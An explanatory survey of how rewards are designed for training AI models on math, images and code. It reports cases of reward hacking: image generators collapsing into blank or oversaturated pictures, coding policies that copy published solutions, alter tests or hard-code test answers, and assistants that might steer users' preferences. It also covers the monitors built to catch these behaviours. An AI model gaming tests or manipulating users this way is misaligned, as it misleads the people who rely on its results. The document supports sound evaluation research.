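Step scores add little to accuracy when a program can check the answer reliably and the policy is sometimes right. The Qwen team's largest step model picked the right answer from eight candidates 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for an outcome-based reward model of the same size. Step checks help more when the policy never succeeds on a prompt, as in VeriGate, or when people want the reasoning as well as the answer, as in a lesson or a proof. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and step feedback elsewhere. They also argue that step feedback can be safer, because an assistant rewarded for a user's eventual satisfaction might steer the user toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, while one rewarded for each action on its merits gains nothing by doing so. They add that the written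 steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Learned step models are weakest at finding wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, which are the errors an answer check can't detect. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model caught 53.9% of the errors, while the one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s published labels caught 3.8%. Training a policy on a step model's scores makes the wrong steps that the model rates as correct more common. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy on the product of step scores, its solutions to hard problems averaged 0.51 on the step model used in training and 0.03 on a different one, and fewer than 2% of its answers were right.

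The difficulty is greater outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step models still focuses mainly on formal reasoning. When a model searches for documents, each step has to be logical and supported by the retrieved passages. Even within mathematics, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing step models usually fail on problems harder than the ones they learned from.

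Before adding step checks, a developer can have experts read a couple of hundred solutions that already pass the answer check, as DeepMind did for each of its models. If wrong steps are rare, the answer check is probably enough. If they are common and matter to users, the developer can keep the answer check in the reward and add exact step checks where they exist. Where they don't, the developer can add a judge that looks for errors in the whole argument.

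## Images: checking counts, colors and positions

A picture has no written steps to check, so a reward for an image generator has to be based on the finished image. Some requests, such as the number, color and position of objects, are easy to check, but whether the picture looks good is much harder to put into criteria. Researchers have trained the same image generators with rewards for meeting checkable requests and with rewards for looking good, and in one case compared the two directly.

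### One prompt, four ways to score it

*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "three red circles to the left of two blue squares" as an example of what image generators get wrong. The prompt specifies two counts, two colors, two shapes and a position. It also requires *attribute binding*, giving each attribute to the object it belongs to. A picture of three blue circles and two red squares has every requested color and shape, but the colors are on the wrong shapes.

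Suppose a generator draws three pictures, each on a plain white background. Picture A meets the request but looks flat. Picture B has beautiful lighting but shows four red circles. Picture C shows three blue circles to the left of two red squares.

A preference reward model gives each image one overall score, as it does for text. PickScore, a public example, learned from people's choices between images generated from the same prompt. It could easily score B highest, since people may notice the lighting before they count the circles.

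An object detector finds the objects in a picture and draws a box around each. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark with prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes", uses a detector to find objects and their colors, then works out their positions from the boxes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, turned these checks into a training reward. For counting prompts it is

reward = 1 − |generated − requested| / requested.

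For a request for three circles, a picture with two or four earns 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and a picture with seven earns 1 − 4/3, or −0.33. The penalty for one extra object shrinks as the requested number grows, so eleven objects instead of ten still earn 0.9. For prompts about color or position, a correct count earns part of the reward and a correct color or position earns the rest, so Picture C would get partial credit.

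A third method asks a vision model questions about the picture. In *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a language model splits the prompt into elements and writes two questions for each. For the element "three" in "a photo of three dogs", it writes "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?" A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the system drops any question on which the two models disagree. The picture's score is the share of the remaining questions that the vision model answers correctly. These scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human judgments of faithfulness to the prompt, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore, which measures how similar a picture and a text are overall.

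Some questions make no sense if the answer to another is no. Davidsonian Scene Graph, a question-based method published later in 2023, therefore records which questions depend on which. For the example prompt, there could be seven:

1. Are there circles?
2. Are the circles red? (depends on 1)
3. Are there three circles? (depends on 1)
4. Are there squares?
5. Are the squares blue? (depends on 4)
6. Are there two squares? (depends on 4)
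7. Are the circles to the left of the squares? (depends on 1 and 4)

If a picture has no squares, the system marks questions 5 to 7 as failed without asking them. If it asked them, a vision model might say that the squares are blue when there are none. Picture B fails only question 3 and scores 6/7, while picture C fails questions 2 and 5 and scores 5/7.

The fourth method uses no learned model. Li and colleagues' program marks the pixels of each color and groups connected pixels into objects. It then classifies each object as a circle, square or triangle from its outline. To check "left of", it averages the horizontal positions of the circles' centers, does the same for the squares, and requires a minimum gap between the two averages. The exact score is 1 if every constraint holds and 0 otherwise. A graded score for training multiplies partial credit by penalties for wrong counts and extra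 objects. For picture B these penalties are 0.85 and 0.8, so its graded score is at most 0.68. Picture C has no red circles or blue squares, and all five of its shapes count as extra, so it scores 0.

| Method | A: correct but flat | B: one circle too many | C: colors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Possibly below B | Possibly highest | Hard to predict |
| Detector, average of the two count rewards | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
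| Seven dependent questions | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Pixel program, graded | 1.00 | At most 0.68 | 0 |
| Pixel program, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows the results if the detector, the vision model and the program make no mistakes. None of the three checkable methods gives picture B any credit for its lighting. The questions work for almost any prompt, while GenEval's rules cover objects, counts, colors and positions, and the pixel program recognizes eight colors and three shapes on a plain background.

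### Training on GenEval's rules

Liu and colleagues apply GRPO to image generators that turn random noise into a picture over many steps. Normally the starting noise is the only source of randomness. GRPO needs varied outputs to compare, so their method adds a little noise at every step. Using 10 steps per picture instead of the usual 40 also made training more than four times faster.

Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, with GenEval's rules as the reward raised its accuracy on GenEval's test prompts from 63% to 95%. Counting improved from 50% to 95%, position from 24% to 99%, and attribute binding from 52% to 86%. The researchers also used learned measures of image quality and human preference to score the model's pictures for other prompts, and they repeated the training without the penalty on drift.

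| Model | GenEval accuracy | Image quality (DeQA) | Aesthetic score | Predicted preference (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Trained without the penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Trained with the penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |

Both trained models score 95% on GenEval, but one produces much worse pictures. A developer watching only the detector's scores would have missed the difference. With the penalty, training takes longer to reach the same reward.

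The penalty also helped when PickScore was the reward, in this case by keeping the pictures varied. Without it, measured quality did not fall, perhaps because the quality measures overlap with PickScore, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. A score computed one picture at a time cannot detect this loss of variety.

Some of the gains carried over to new prompts. A model trained on 60 kinds of object reached 90% accuracy on 20 other kinds, up from 64%. A model trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. But Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Space Right*, found that when they trained on GenEval-style prompts and rules, accuracy on similar prompts kept rising while accuracy on different spatial prompts eventually fell below its level before this training. They attribute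 this to scoring rules that fail on less orderly scenes, especially when one object partly hides another, and to training that starts with complex combinations before the model has learned the basic skills. They replaced the rules with a vision model that chooses tools, such as a depth estimator, to check each claim. With this verifier and a curriculum that goes from basic skills to combinations, the same image generator's average score rose from 78.4 to 83.9.

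Li and colleagues also note that GenEval2, a 2025 successor, replaced the detector with a vision-language model because the detector's scores agreed less with human judgments as image generators improved.

### How image generators exploit each reward

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared the side effects of four rewards for training Janus-Pro, an open image generator. The rewards came from a preference model called HPS, a detector called Grounding DINO, a vision-language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt, and a combination of HPS and the detector.

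The preference model, HPS, led to vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps. The detector and the matching model led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle, and the pictures became less varied and less realistic. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate improvements, but the colors remained unnatural.

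Distorted objects appeared under all four rewards. Tennis rackets were bent in impossible ways, people had duplicate limbs, and one human body had a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one visibly flawed picture for the same prompt. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, scored the clean one higher in 46 and scored the flawed one higher in 13. Ties are understandable because a chair with a twisted leg still counts as a chair. HPS never tied, but it scored the clean picture higher in only 108 pairs, little better than chance. Neither reward was good at detecting distortion, so adding them together could not solve the problem.

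Hong and colleagues then built a check for these flaws. Using about 200 labeled pictures, they automatically refined the wording of a question asking a vision model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "no". It was higher for the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. When they added this reward to the detector reward, GPT-4o's realism rating for the smaller version of Janus-Pro rose from 0.41 to 0.56. When they added it to HPS instead, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The researchers attribute that drop to less exaggerated color.

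An image generator can also exploit a reward that involves no outside judge. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) add noise to a generator's own pictures and reward it for predicting that noise accurately. When they trained on every step of the process, the generator easily collapsed into blank or textureless pictures, which make the noise trivial to predict. Training only on the later steps prevented this.

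### Scenes that come with their own checker

Li and colleagues avoid the detector's mistakes by choosing prompts that a pixel program can check. Their difficulty is writing large numbers of prompts that are complicated but possible. "A contains B", "B contains C" and "C contains A" are each reasonable, and any two can hold together, but all three cannot. The task generator therefore starts with a scene:

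1. It places colored shapes on a canvas, each with a position and a size.
2. It lists the statements about the scene that are true, such as "the pink triangles are in one row".
3. It selects some of these statements as constraints.
4. It turns them into a prompt with fixed sentence templates.

The original scene proves that the prompt can be satisfied. As a check, the program has to accept a drawing of that scene and reject the same drawing after the generator changes one constraint. The full system has 46 types of constraint, including "twice as many" and "each circle is inside a different square".

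The verifier applies its rules consistently, but the rules don't always match what people see. It agreed with 94.7% of 508 human labels, but the researchers had already used those labels to adjust it. The version they froze before those adjustments agreed with 89.4%, which is a fairer estimate of agreement on new pictures. Typical difficulties are blurred edges and colors between two categories, such as purple shading into pink.

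Before training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium met every constraint in 2.8% of the 10,000 benchmark tasks. Li and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' method to train it on easy tasks, which added at most one type of constraint to the colors, shapes and counts. This raised accuracy to 28.3%. In the middle fifth of the benchmark by difficulty, where every task was harder than any in training, accuracy rose from 0.4% to 17.5%. It reached only 1.4% in the hardest fifth, where the average partial score for counts was 0.87 but all the counts were right in only 15% of tasks. Training on easy tasks mostly taught the model to satisfy single constraints rather than many at once. Training on tasks as hard as the benchmark raised overall accuracy to 46.6%.

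More surprisingly, training on colored shapes improved ordinary pictures. Accuracy on GenEval rose from 61.6% to 72.9%, with most of the gain in position and counting. The same model reached 68.8% after training on the reward from GenEval2, whose prompts name real objects. The spelling of words in pictures also improved, although the training tasks contained no text. Three annotators compared pictures for 160 natural prompts without knowing which model had made them. The trained model had a win rate of 71.6% against the untrained one, with ties counted as half a win (95% interval about 66% to 77%).

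The training also seems to have made the images look slightly worse. For one prompt, the trained model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading, much like the shapes it had trained on. Two learned measures of appearance also fell slightly, the aesthetic score from 5.52 to 5.48 and a version of HPS from 0.300 to 0.294. When half the training prompts came from GenEval2, with GenEval2's own reward, the shading returned and both measures ended a little above their starting values (5.53 and 0.302), but accuracy on the shape benchmark was lower, at 21.8%. The evidence that appearance got worse is thin, since it consists of one pictured vase and two small declines without error margins. The evidence that the mixture is useful is better, since annotators preferred it to training on GenEval2 alone by 58.6% to 41.4%.

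### Preferences and checklists in the same reward

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares preference rewards, checklists and combinations of the two on the same image generator. The study comes from Arena, a company that ranks image generators by having users vote between two pictures without knowing which models made them. The researchers trained a preference reward model on about 5 million of these votes. They also had a language model break 10,000 prompts into about 182,000 dependent yes/no questions, an average of 18 per prompt. A vision model answered the questions, and the share of yes answers became the *faithfulness* reward.

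The trained model was FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator with 32 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compared pictures from the trained and untrained versions for 1,000 prompts, judging each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first picture. A score of 0.5 means the two versions are equally good. GPT-5.4 served as a second judge, and PickScore as a second preference reward.

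| Reward | Arena's preference model, Gemini as judge | PickScore, Gemini as judge | Arena's preference model, GPT-5.4 as judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Faithfulness questions only | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Both | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| Both, plus constraints on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
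| Both, plus constraints on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.611 |

With only the preference reward, pictures kept looking good but followed their prompts less and less closely as training went on. Training on the faithfulness questions alone made pictures worse overall, and they lost detail and requested styles and scenery. Using both rewards beat using either one alone in all four comparisons. A published recipe that combines two preference models and CLIPScore with detector and text-reading rewards won only 29.0% of comparisons with Gemini as the judge, so the number of rewards doesn't fully explain the improvement.

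Ban and colleagues normalize each reward separately, as in *GDPO*, then add them with equal weight. A normalized score of 0 is therefore the batch average.

### When extra objects are a mistake

The faithfulness questions check whether things are present, so a picture rarely scores lower for including more. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model trained on both rewards drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse makes it easier for a vision model to detect toys, but it spoils the idea of toys that appear only in steam.

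Ban and colleagues therefore added questions about absence, such as whether the picture is free of prominent objects that the prompt did not request. These *constraint* questions did harm as well as good when applied to every prompt. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style probably won't mind a woman or some flowers on it, but the generator learned to leave such things out. In one case it replaced a pleasant background with flat white.

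The solution was to count the constraint reward only for strict prompts. Before training, a language model labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, and "cat in red moccasins" is open. About 31% of the prompts were strict. Two of the researchers also labeled 400 prompts, and the model's labels matched theirs on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases.

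Gated constraints did better than constraints applied to every prompt in all four columns, though by only 0.6 points in one. Their advantage over no constraints is less certain. It was 5.3 points with Arena's preference model and Gemini as judge and 7.4 with PickScore and GPT-5.4, but only about 0.4 in the other two columns. (The paper's text reports gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points under Gemini, but the win rates in its table give 5.3 and 0.4.) On 791 prompts from another source, the gated version won 56.3% of comparisons, the version without constraints 55.6%, and the version with constraints on every prompt 49.9%. These results are good evidence that badly targeted constraints hurt, but weaker evidence that well-targeted ones help.

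### A veto instead of another reward

Ban and colleagues reviewed 205 failures by the best of these models and found two recurring problems. The model added garbled text that the prompt hadn't requested, and it made pictures look photographic when the prompt called for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector question for each problem. The first, about garbled text, can be answered from the picture alone. A shift toward a photographic style is easier to see by comparison, so the second question is whether the new picture looks more photographic than the untrained model's picture for the same prompt.

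The obvious way to use the detectors is to add a fourth reward for passing them. Ban and colleagues used a one-sided veto instead. If a detector finds a problem, the picture loses any above-average preference score:

adjusted preference = z − v × max(z, 0).

Here z is the normalized preference score, and v is 1 if a relevant detector finds a problem and 0 otherwise. A picture gets no extra reward for passing the detectors. A gate also keeps a photographic look from counting against a picture when the prompt asks for a photograph.

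An attractive picture with garbled text might have a preference score of +1.5, and a dull one without text a score of −0.5. If the detectors flag half the batch, an additive reward, once normalized, subtracts 1 from the first picture and adds 1 to the second, so both score +0.5. The dull picture is then above average only because it has no garbled text, and training makes pictures like it more likely. Under the veto, the first picture drops to 0 and the second stays at −0.5, so the detectors raise neither score.

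The researchers prefer a veto because they think a reward for avoiding known flaws gives the generator a new target to exploit. The results are consistent with this explanation. With Arena's preference model and Gemini as judge, the additive version won 52.6% of comparisons and the veto version won 63.5%. The veto version also led by 9 to 17 points in the other three columns. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not examine what the additive version's pictures had in common.

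The veto version still did no better than the model without any detectors, which won 64.2% of comparisons. On the 791 outside prompts, both won 56.3%. But the model trained with detectors won more often on following the prompt and on clean text, and less often on composition. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the two models' parameter changes. The combined model won 66.0% of comparisons on the main prompts and 60.1% on the outside ones, more than either original model.

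### What the voters preferred

All of these win rates come from model judges and from a single training run per reward. The researchers chose the best of five checkpoints from each run using the same 1,000 prompts they report results on, which biases every figure slightly upward. The error margins, about 2.5 points either way, cover the choice of prompts but not chance differences between training runs. These limitations probably don't explain the large gaps, such as the failure of the faithfulness questions alone, but they could explain a difference of a point or two.

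Live blind votes by Arena's users, a more independent test, also favored both trained models over the untrained FLUX.2-dev, but by smaller margins than the model judge, Gemini, had given. The untrained model had a rating of 1,133, the model with gated constraints 1,190, and the averaged model 1,202. On the usual rating scale, a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The gated model's 57-point lead therefore corresponds to a win rate of about 58%, compared with 64% from Gemini, and the averaged model's 69-point lead to about 60%, compared with 66%.

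The researchers repeated the training on Ideogram 4, a stronger open generator, and added a reward for correct spelling because training had damaged its ability to draw text. Training with the preference reward alone made the model much worse as judged by Gemini, with a win rate of 0.266. The win rate was 0.401 with faithfulness questions and 0.553 with gated constraints. Live voters rated the gated-constraints version about 20 points above the original, equivalent to winning roughly 53% of the time.

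The live votes tested only the combined rewards. No person compared the model trained on preferences alone with the one trained on both, so the ranking of the rewards still depends on Gemini and GPT-5.4. The voters came from the same site that supplied the preference data and training prompts, so other users might see a smaller improvement. A developer with far fewer votes than Arena could still benefit. With 100,000 votes instead of 5 million, the gated reward won 60.7% of comparisons, and with 10,000 it won 53.7%.

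## Code: passing tests and being fit to use

A computer can run a program and compare the result with what the user wanted, which it can't do with a letter or a picture. Tests have therefore become the standard reward for training coding models. Code is also a good place to measure what tests miss, because software projects already have *maintainers*, who read each proposed change and decide whether to accept it.

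### How a test suite becomes a reward

A *unit test* runs code on a chosen input and checks the result. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the developer has three tests for it. The policy writes three programs. Program A sorts the list and returns the middle number, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list's length is even. Program B returns the number in the middle position without sorting first. Program C stores the answers to the three tests and returns 0 for any other list.

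| Test | Correct answer | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 4, 9, 10, 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9, 1, 2 (added later) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (added later) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |

The three original tests all use sorted lists of odd length, so every program passes them. B and C fail both later tests. Under an all-or-nothing rule, A earns 1 and the others earn 0. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, B and C still earn 3/5.

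A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed gives the policy something to learn from even when it never passes them all, but it lets passes on some tests make up for failures on others. This problem is worse when the task is to fix a bug in existing software. Developers usually grade a fix with new tests that fail until the bug is gone, plus older tests that confirm the change broke nothing else. With 2 new tests and 18 old ones, a policy that changes nothing passes the old tests and earns 0.9.

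The all-or-nothing rule avoids this, and Alibaba's Qwen team uses it in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding models. The team collects pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that maintainers have accepted, separates each into the fix and its tests, and restores the project to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Meeting this requirement shows that the tests detect the original problem, but not that they match the written request given to the model being trained.

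### Tests that are too weak or too strict

The three original median tests are too weak, but a test can also be too strict. If a sixth test required the error message for an empty list to read exactly "empty list", program A would fail because it words the message differently, even though the user never specified the wording.

Both faults are common in published benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which come from the history of real software projects. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, five of whom reviewed each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Some tests enforced details that the request never mentioned, while others were so weak that incomplete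 fixes passed. Some requests omitted requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and others pointed toward the wrong behavior.

The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose them in only 4.1%. Weak tests are probably harder to notice than tests that reject correct programs, because a wrong program that passes produces no error to investigate.

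The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still need 8 to 14 points from broken ones to reach 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

Tests used for training can be so weak that they accept wrong code or so strict that they reject correct code. *The Verification Horizon* describes a filter for both problems, which uses a language model to explore each project and judge whether the request is clear and whether the tests match it. The version that also saw the reference fix had an F1 score against human labels of 91% for clarity and 81% for the match. Bad tasks were especially common among those that a policy never solved, so developers who train on the hardest tasks may be selecting broken ones. Training on filtered tasks improved results on two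 of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

### Programs written for the tests

Program C is a simple case of reward hacking. In larger projects, a policy can also look up the published solution, alter the tests, or tailor its code to the tests it can see. Fixing the tests does not prevent all of these behaviors, because a copied solution may be correct and still pass.

The Qwen team built a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network use and edited files. During training, the policy lost reward for attempts that matched a list of suspicious patterns. The team added patterns to the list as it found new shortcuts. Like the step checks in mathematics, the monitor checks how the policy reached a result. The figures below are averages over three benchmarks.

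| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Took a flagged shortcut | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests after a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the policy that cheated more. On SWE-bench Verified, the best known of the three benchmarks, the monitor flagged shortcuts in 51.5% of the unmonitored policy's attempts. These figures may understate the monitored policy's cheating, because the same monitor was used to train and grade it, and the policy could have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses. They may also understate the unmonitored policy's ability, since it could probably have solved some of the problems it cheated on.

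In a separate analysis of attempts on training tasks, the pass rate was 60.0% overall, 72.3% when the policy retrieved the published solution, and 51.6% when it overfitted its code to visible tests. Retrieval occurred in only 4.3% of attempts and overfitting in 30.0%. Most of the shortcuts that remained brought no advantage, probably because the researchers had already closed off several obvious leaks, such as later versions of the project's own files.

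### What maintainers would accept

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with overall human verdicts on the same code. Its *Research Update* of August 2025 used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge (accept into the project) without substantial further work.

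Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults, such as code that was hard to maintain. One lacked core functionality. METR estimated that repairing them would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time needed for the whole task. None of the four was mergeable, but with so few cases, the true rate of mergeable solutions could be as high as about one half.

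In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison based on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Most of these pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of those that passed.

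That estimate includes a correction for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Before the correction, the models' merge rates were 34.9 points below their test scores on average, and after it they were 24.2 points below. With only 47 changes, the 68% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points, so a merge rate of 34% could be corrected to anything from 42% to 62%. The correction also assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about models' code as about people's.

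Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests: poor quality (such as ignoring the project's style), breaking other code, and failing to solve the problem. The last two are failures of behavior, so better tests could have caught some of them. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

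The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. But it also favored them, because the maintainers ignored missing tests. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems in the models' code. The study covered only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, and stronger models have appeared since. There was weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than merge rates, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

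A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect measure of quality. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied pull requests in which coding agents claimed to make software faster. They reran 30 that maintainers had merged. By the study's criterion, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 improved speed by less than claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that no test covered. In the full sample of 1,262 fixes, acceptance depended more on the project's history with the agent than on the content of the fix. Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark, although a program can measure speed and a reader can easily misjudge it.

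### Better tests

Hiding the tests stops a policy from copying their answers, but it doesn't make up for weak tests. Adding more tests helps only if they are correct. When one model writes both a program and its tests, the same mistake can affect both. If the model doesn't account for empty lists, it will probably write code that fails on them and tests that leave them out.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, therefore split the work between two agents. One reads the bug report and writes a test without seeing any attempted fix. The other repairs the code and can revise it when the test fails, but cannot change the test. On SWE-bench Verified, everything depended on the quality of the tests:

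| Repair agent | Source of the tests | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 61.2% |
| Untrained | The same untrained model | 57.3% |
| Untrained | GPT-5.6 | 65.3% |
| Trained | None | 68.3% |
| Trained | Trained test agent | 72.6% |

The untrained model's tests hurt more than they helped. Only 22.2% of them failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix, compared with 62.2% after training. With the trained model's tests, the trained repair agent scored 4.3 points higher than it did alone, but this took more computation.

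Tao and colleagues train the test agent by scoring its tests. A test gets no reward unless it rejects the faulty code and accepts the reference fix. If it does both, they run it on up to eight other attempted fixes known to be right or wrong, and average the share of right ones it accepts with the share of wrong ones it rejects. The reward is 0.2 if this average is below 80%, 0.5 if it is between 80% and 100%, and 1 if the test makes no mistakes. For example, a test that accepts all four correct fixes and rejects three of four wrong ones averages 87.5% and gets 0.5. The averaging prevents a test from scoring well by accepting everything.

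A *mutation check* also checks the tests, by breaking the code on purpose. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 284 software tasks, uses one for 90 tasks in which the model has to write tests. The model's tests have to pass on working code, then fail after a stub that does nothing replaces the relevant part of the code.

This check catches tests that check nothing, but weak tests can still pass it. The three original median tests would pass because they would fail if the function returned nothing, yet they accept program B. A stricter check would make a smaller change to the function, such as removing the step that sorts the list.

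### Rubrics for code quality

*SWE Atlas* also grades its tasks with expert-written rubrics. In 70 of them, a model has to reorganize code without changing its behavior. The project's tests confirm that the behavior is the same, and rubrics check whether the model removed the duplication and deleted the old code. With tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks. Pass rates on the rubrics were 15 to 40 points lower, even though the models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both newer than any in METR's studies. Part of the gap comes from strict grading, since a solution fails if the judge decides, even mistakenly, that it misses one mandatory criterion.

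Rubrics can also replace tests when running the code takes a lot of resources. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a project and write weighted criteria for a fix, including that the edit be no larger than necessary and not weaken any tests. GPT-5 then graded 16 candidate fixes against these criteria without running them. The study compared several ways of picking one candidate and used the benchmark's hidden tests to check each pick.

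| Method of picking one of 16 fixes | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a generated reference fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| One overall score from a judge | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The overall judge, a holistic baseline, beat generated tests with both models. The rubric's lead of about four points over the judge may come partly from exploring the project, since the judge saw only the request and the fix. But exploration alone wasn't enough to beat the judge, because the model that wrote the tests and reference fixes had also explored the project.

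The rubrics sometimes rejected fixes that passed the hidden tests. GPT-5 reviewed these disagreements in a sample of 100 tasks and rated 54% of the failed criteria useful, often because the fix missed the root cause or an unusual input. It rated the other 46% redundant, too specific or otherwise mistaken. Using the rubrics as a training reward would therefore penalize a good deal of acceptable code.

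For web pages, *The Verification Horizon* tested rubrics with about 26 items per task. When a model judge graded code and screenshots against these rubrics, its ranking of eight models correlated at 0.81 to 0.91 with the human ranking. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between two pages. Averaging over hundreds of tasks makes the judge usable for ranking models, but GRPO depends on comparing individual outputs, where the judge often disagreed with people. In training, policies learned to raise these judges' scores by writing longer code. A judge that watched a program click through each page in a browser worked better as a reward, and the code stayed about the same length.

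The same study directly compares checklists with overall scores for whole software projects. An evaluating agent broke each specification into requirements, checked them, and reported both the share that the project met and one overall score. Neither measure consistently tracked the projects' real test results better, although the Qwen team says the overall score did. The checklist had the higher correlation under three of five versions of the evaluator's instructions, including the highest of all, 0.62. The overall score had the higher correlation under the other two, including the version the team adopted, where it led by 0.60 to 0.56. Adding more rules to the adopted instructions made the evaluator worse on most measures.

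Users' reactions to a coding assistant are overall judgments that developers can collect with little extra effort. The Qwen team had a language model label more than 500,000 exchanges between engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 20.0% of users' messages expressed disapproval and 3.5% expressed approval. The team then trained a policy to make the approved responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. It fixed 59.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a policy trained only to imitate all the responses. Training on overall human judgments can therefore improve test results too.

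### Proofs and their specifications

A test covers one input, while a *formal proof* can cover every input. The developer writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the program always satisfies it. The proof doesn't cover requirements missing from the specification. A specification for the median might require that at least half the numbers be no larger than the result and at least half be no smaller. No proof could exist for program B, because it returns 1 for the list 9, 1, 2. But for 1, 2, 3, 4, any result from 2 to 3 satisfies the specification, so a program that returned 2 instead of 2.5 could have a valid proof.

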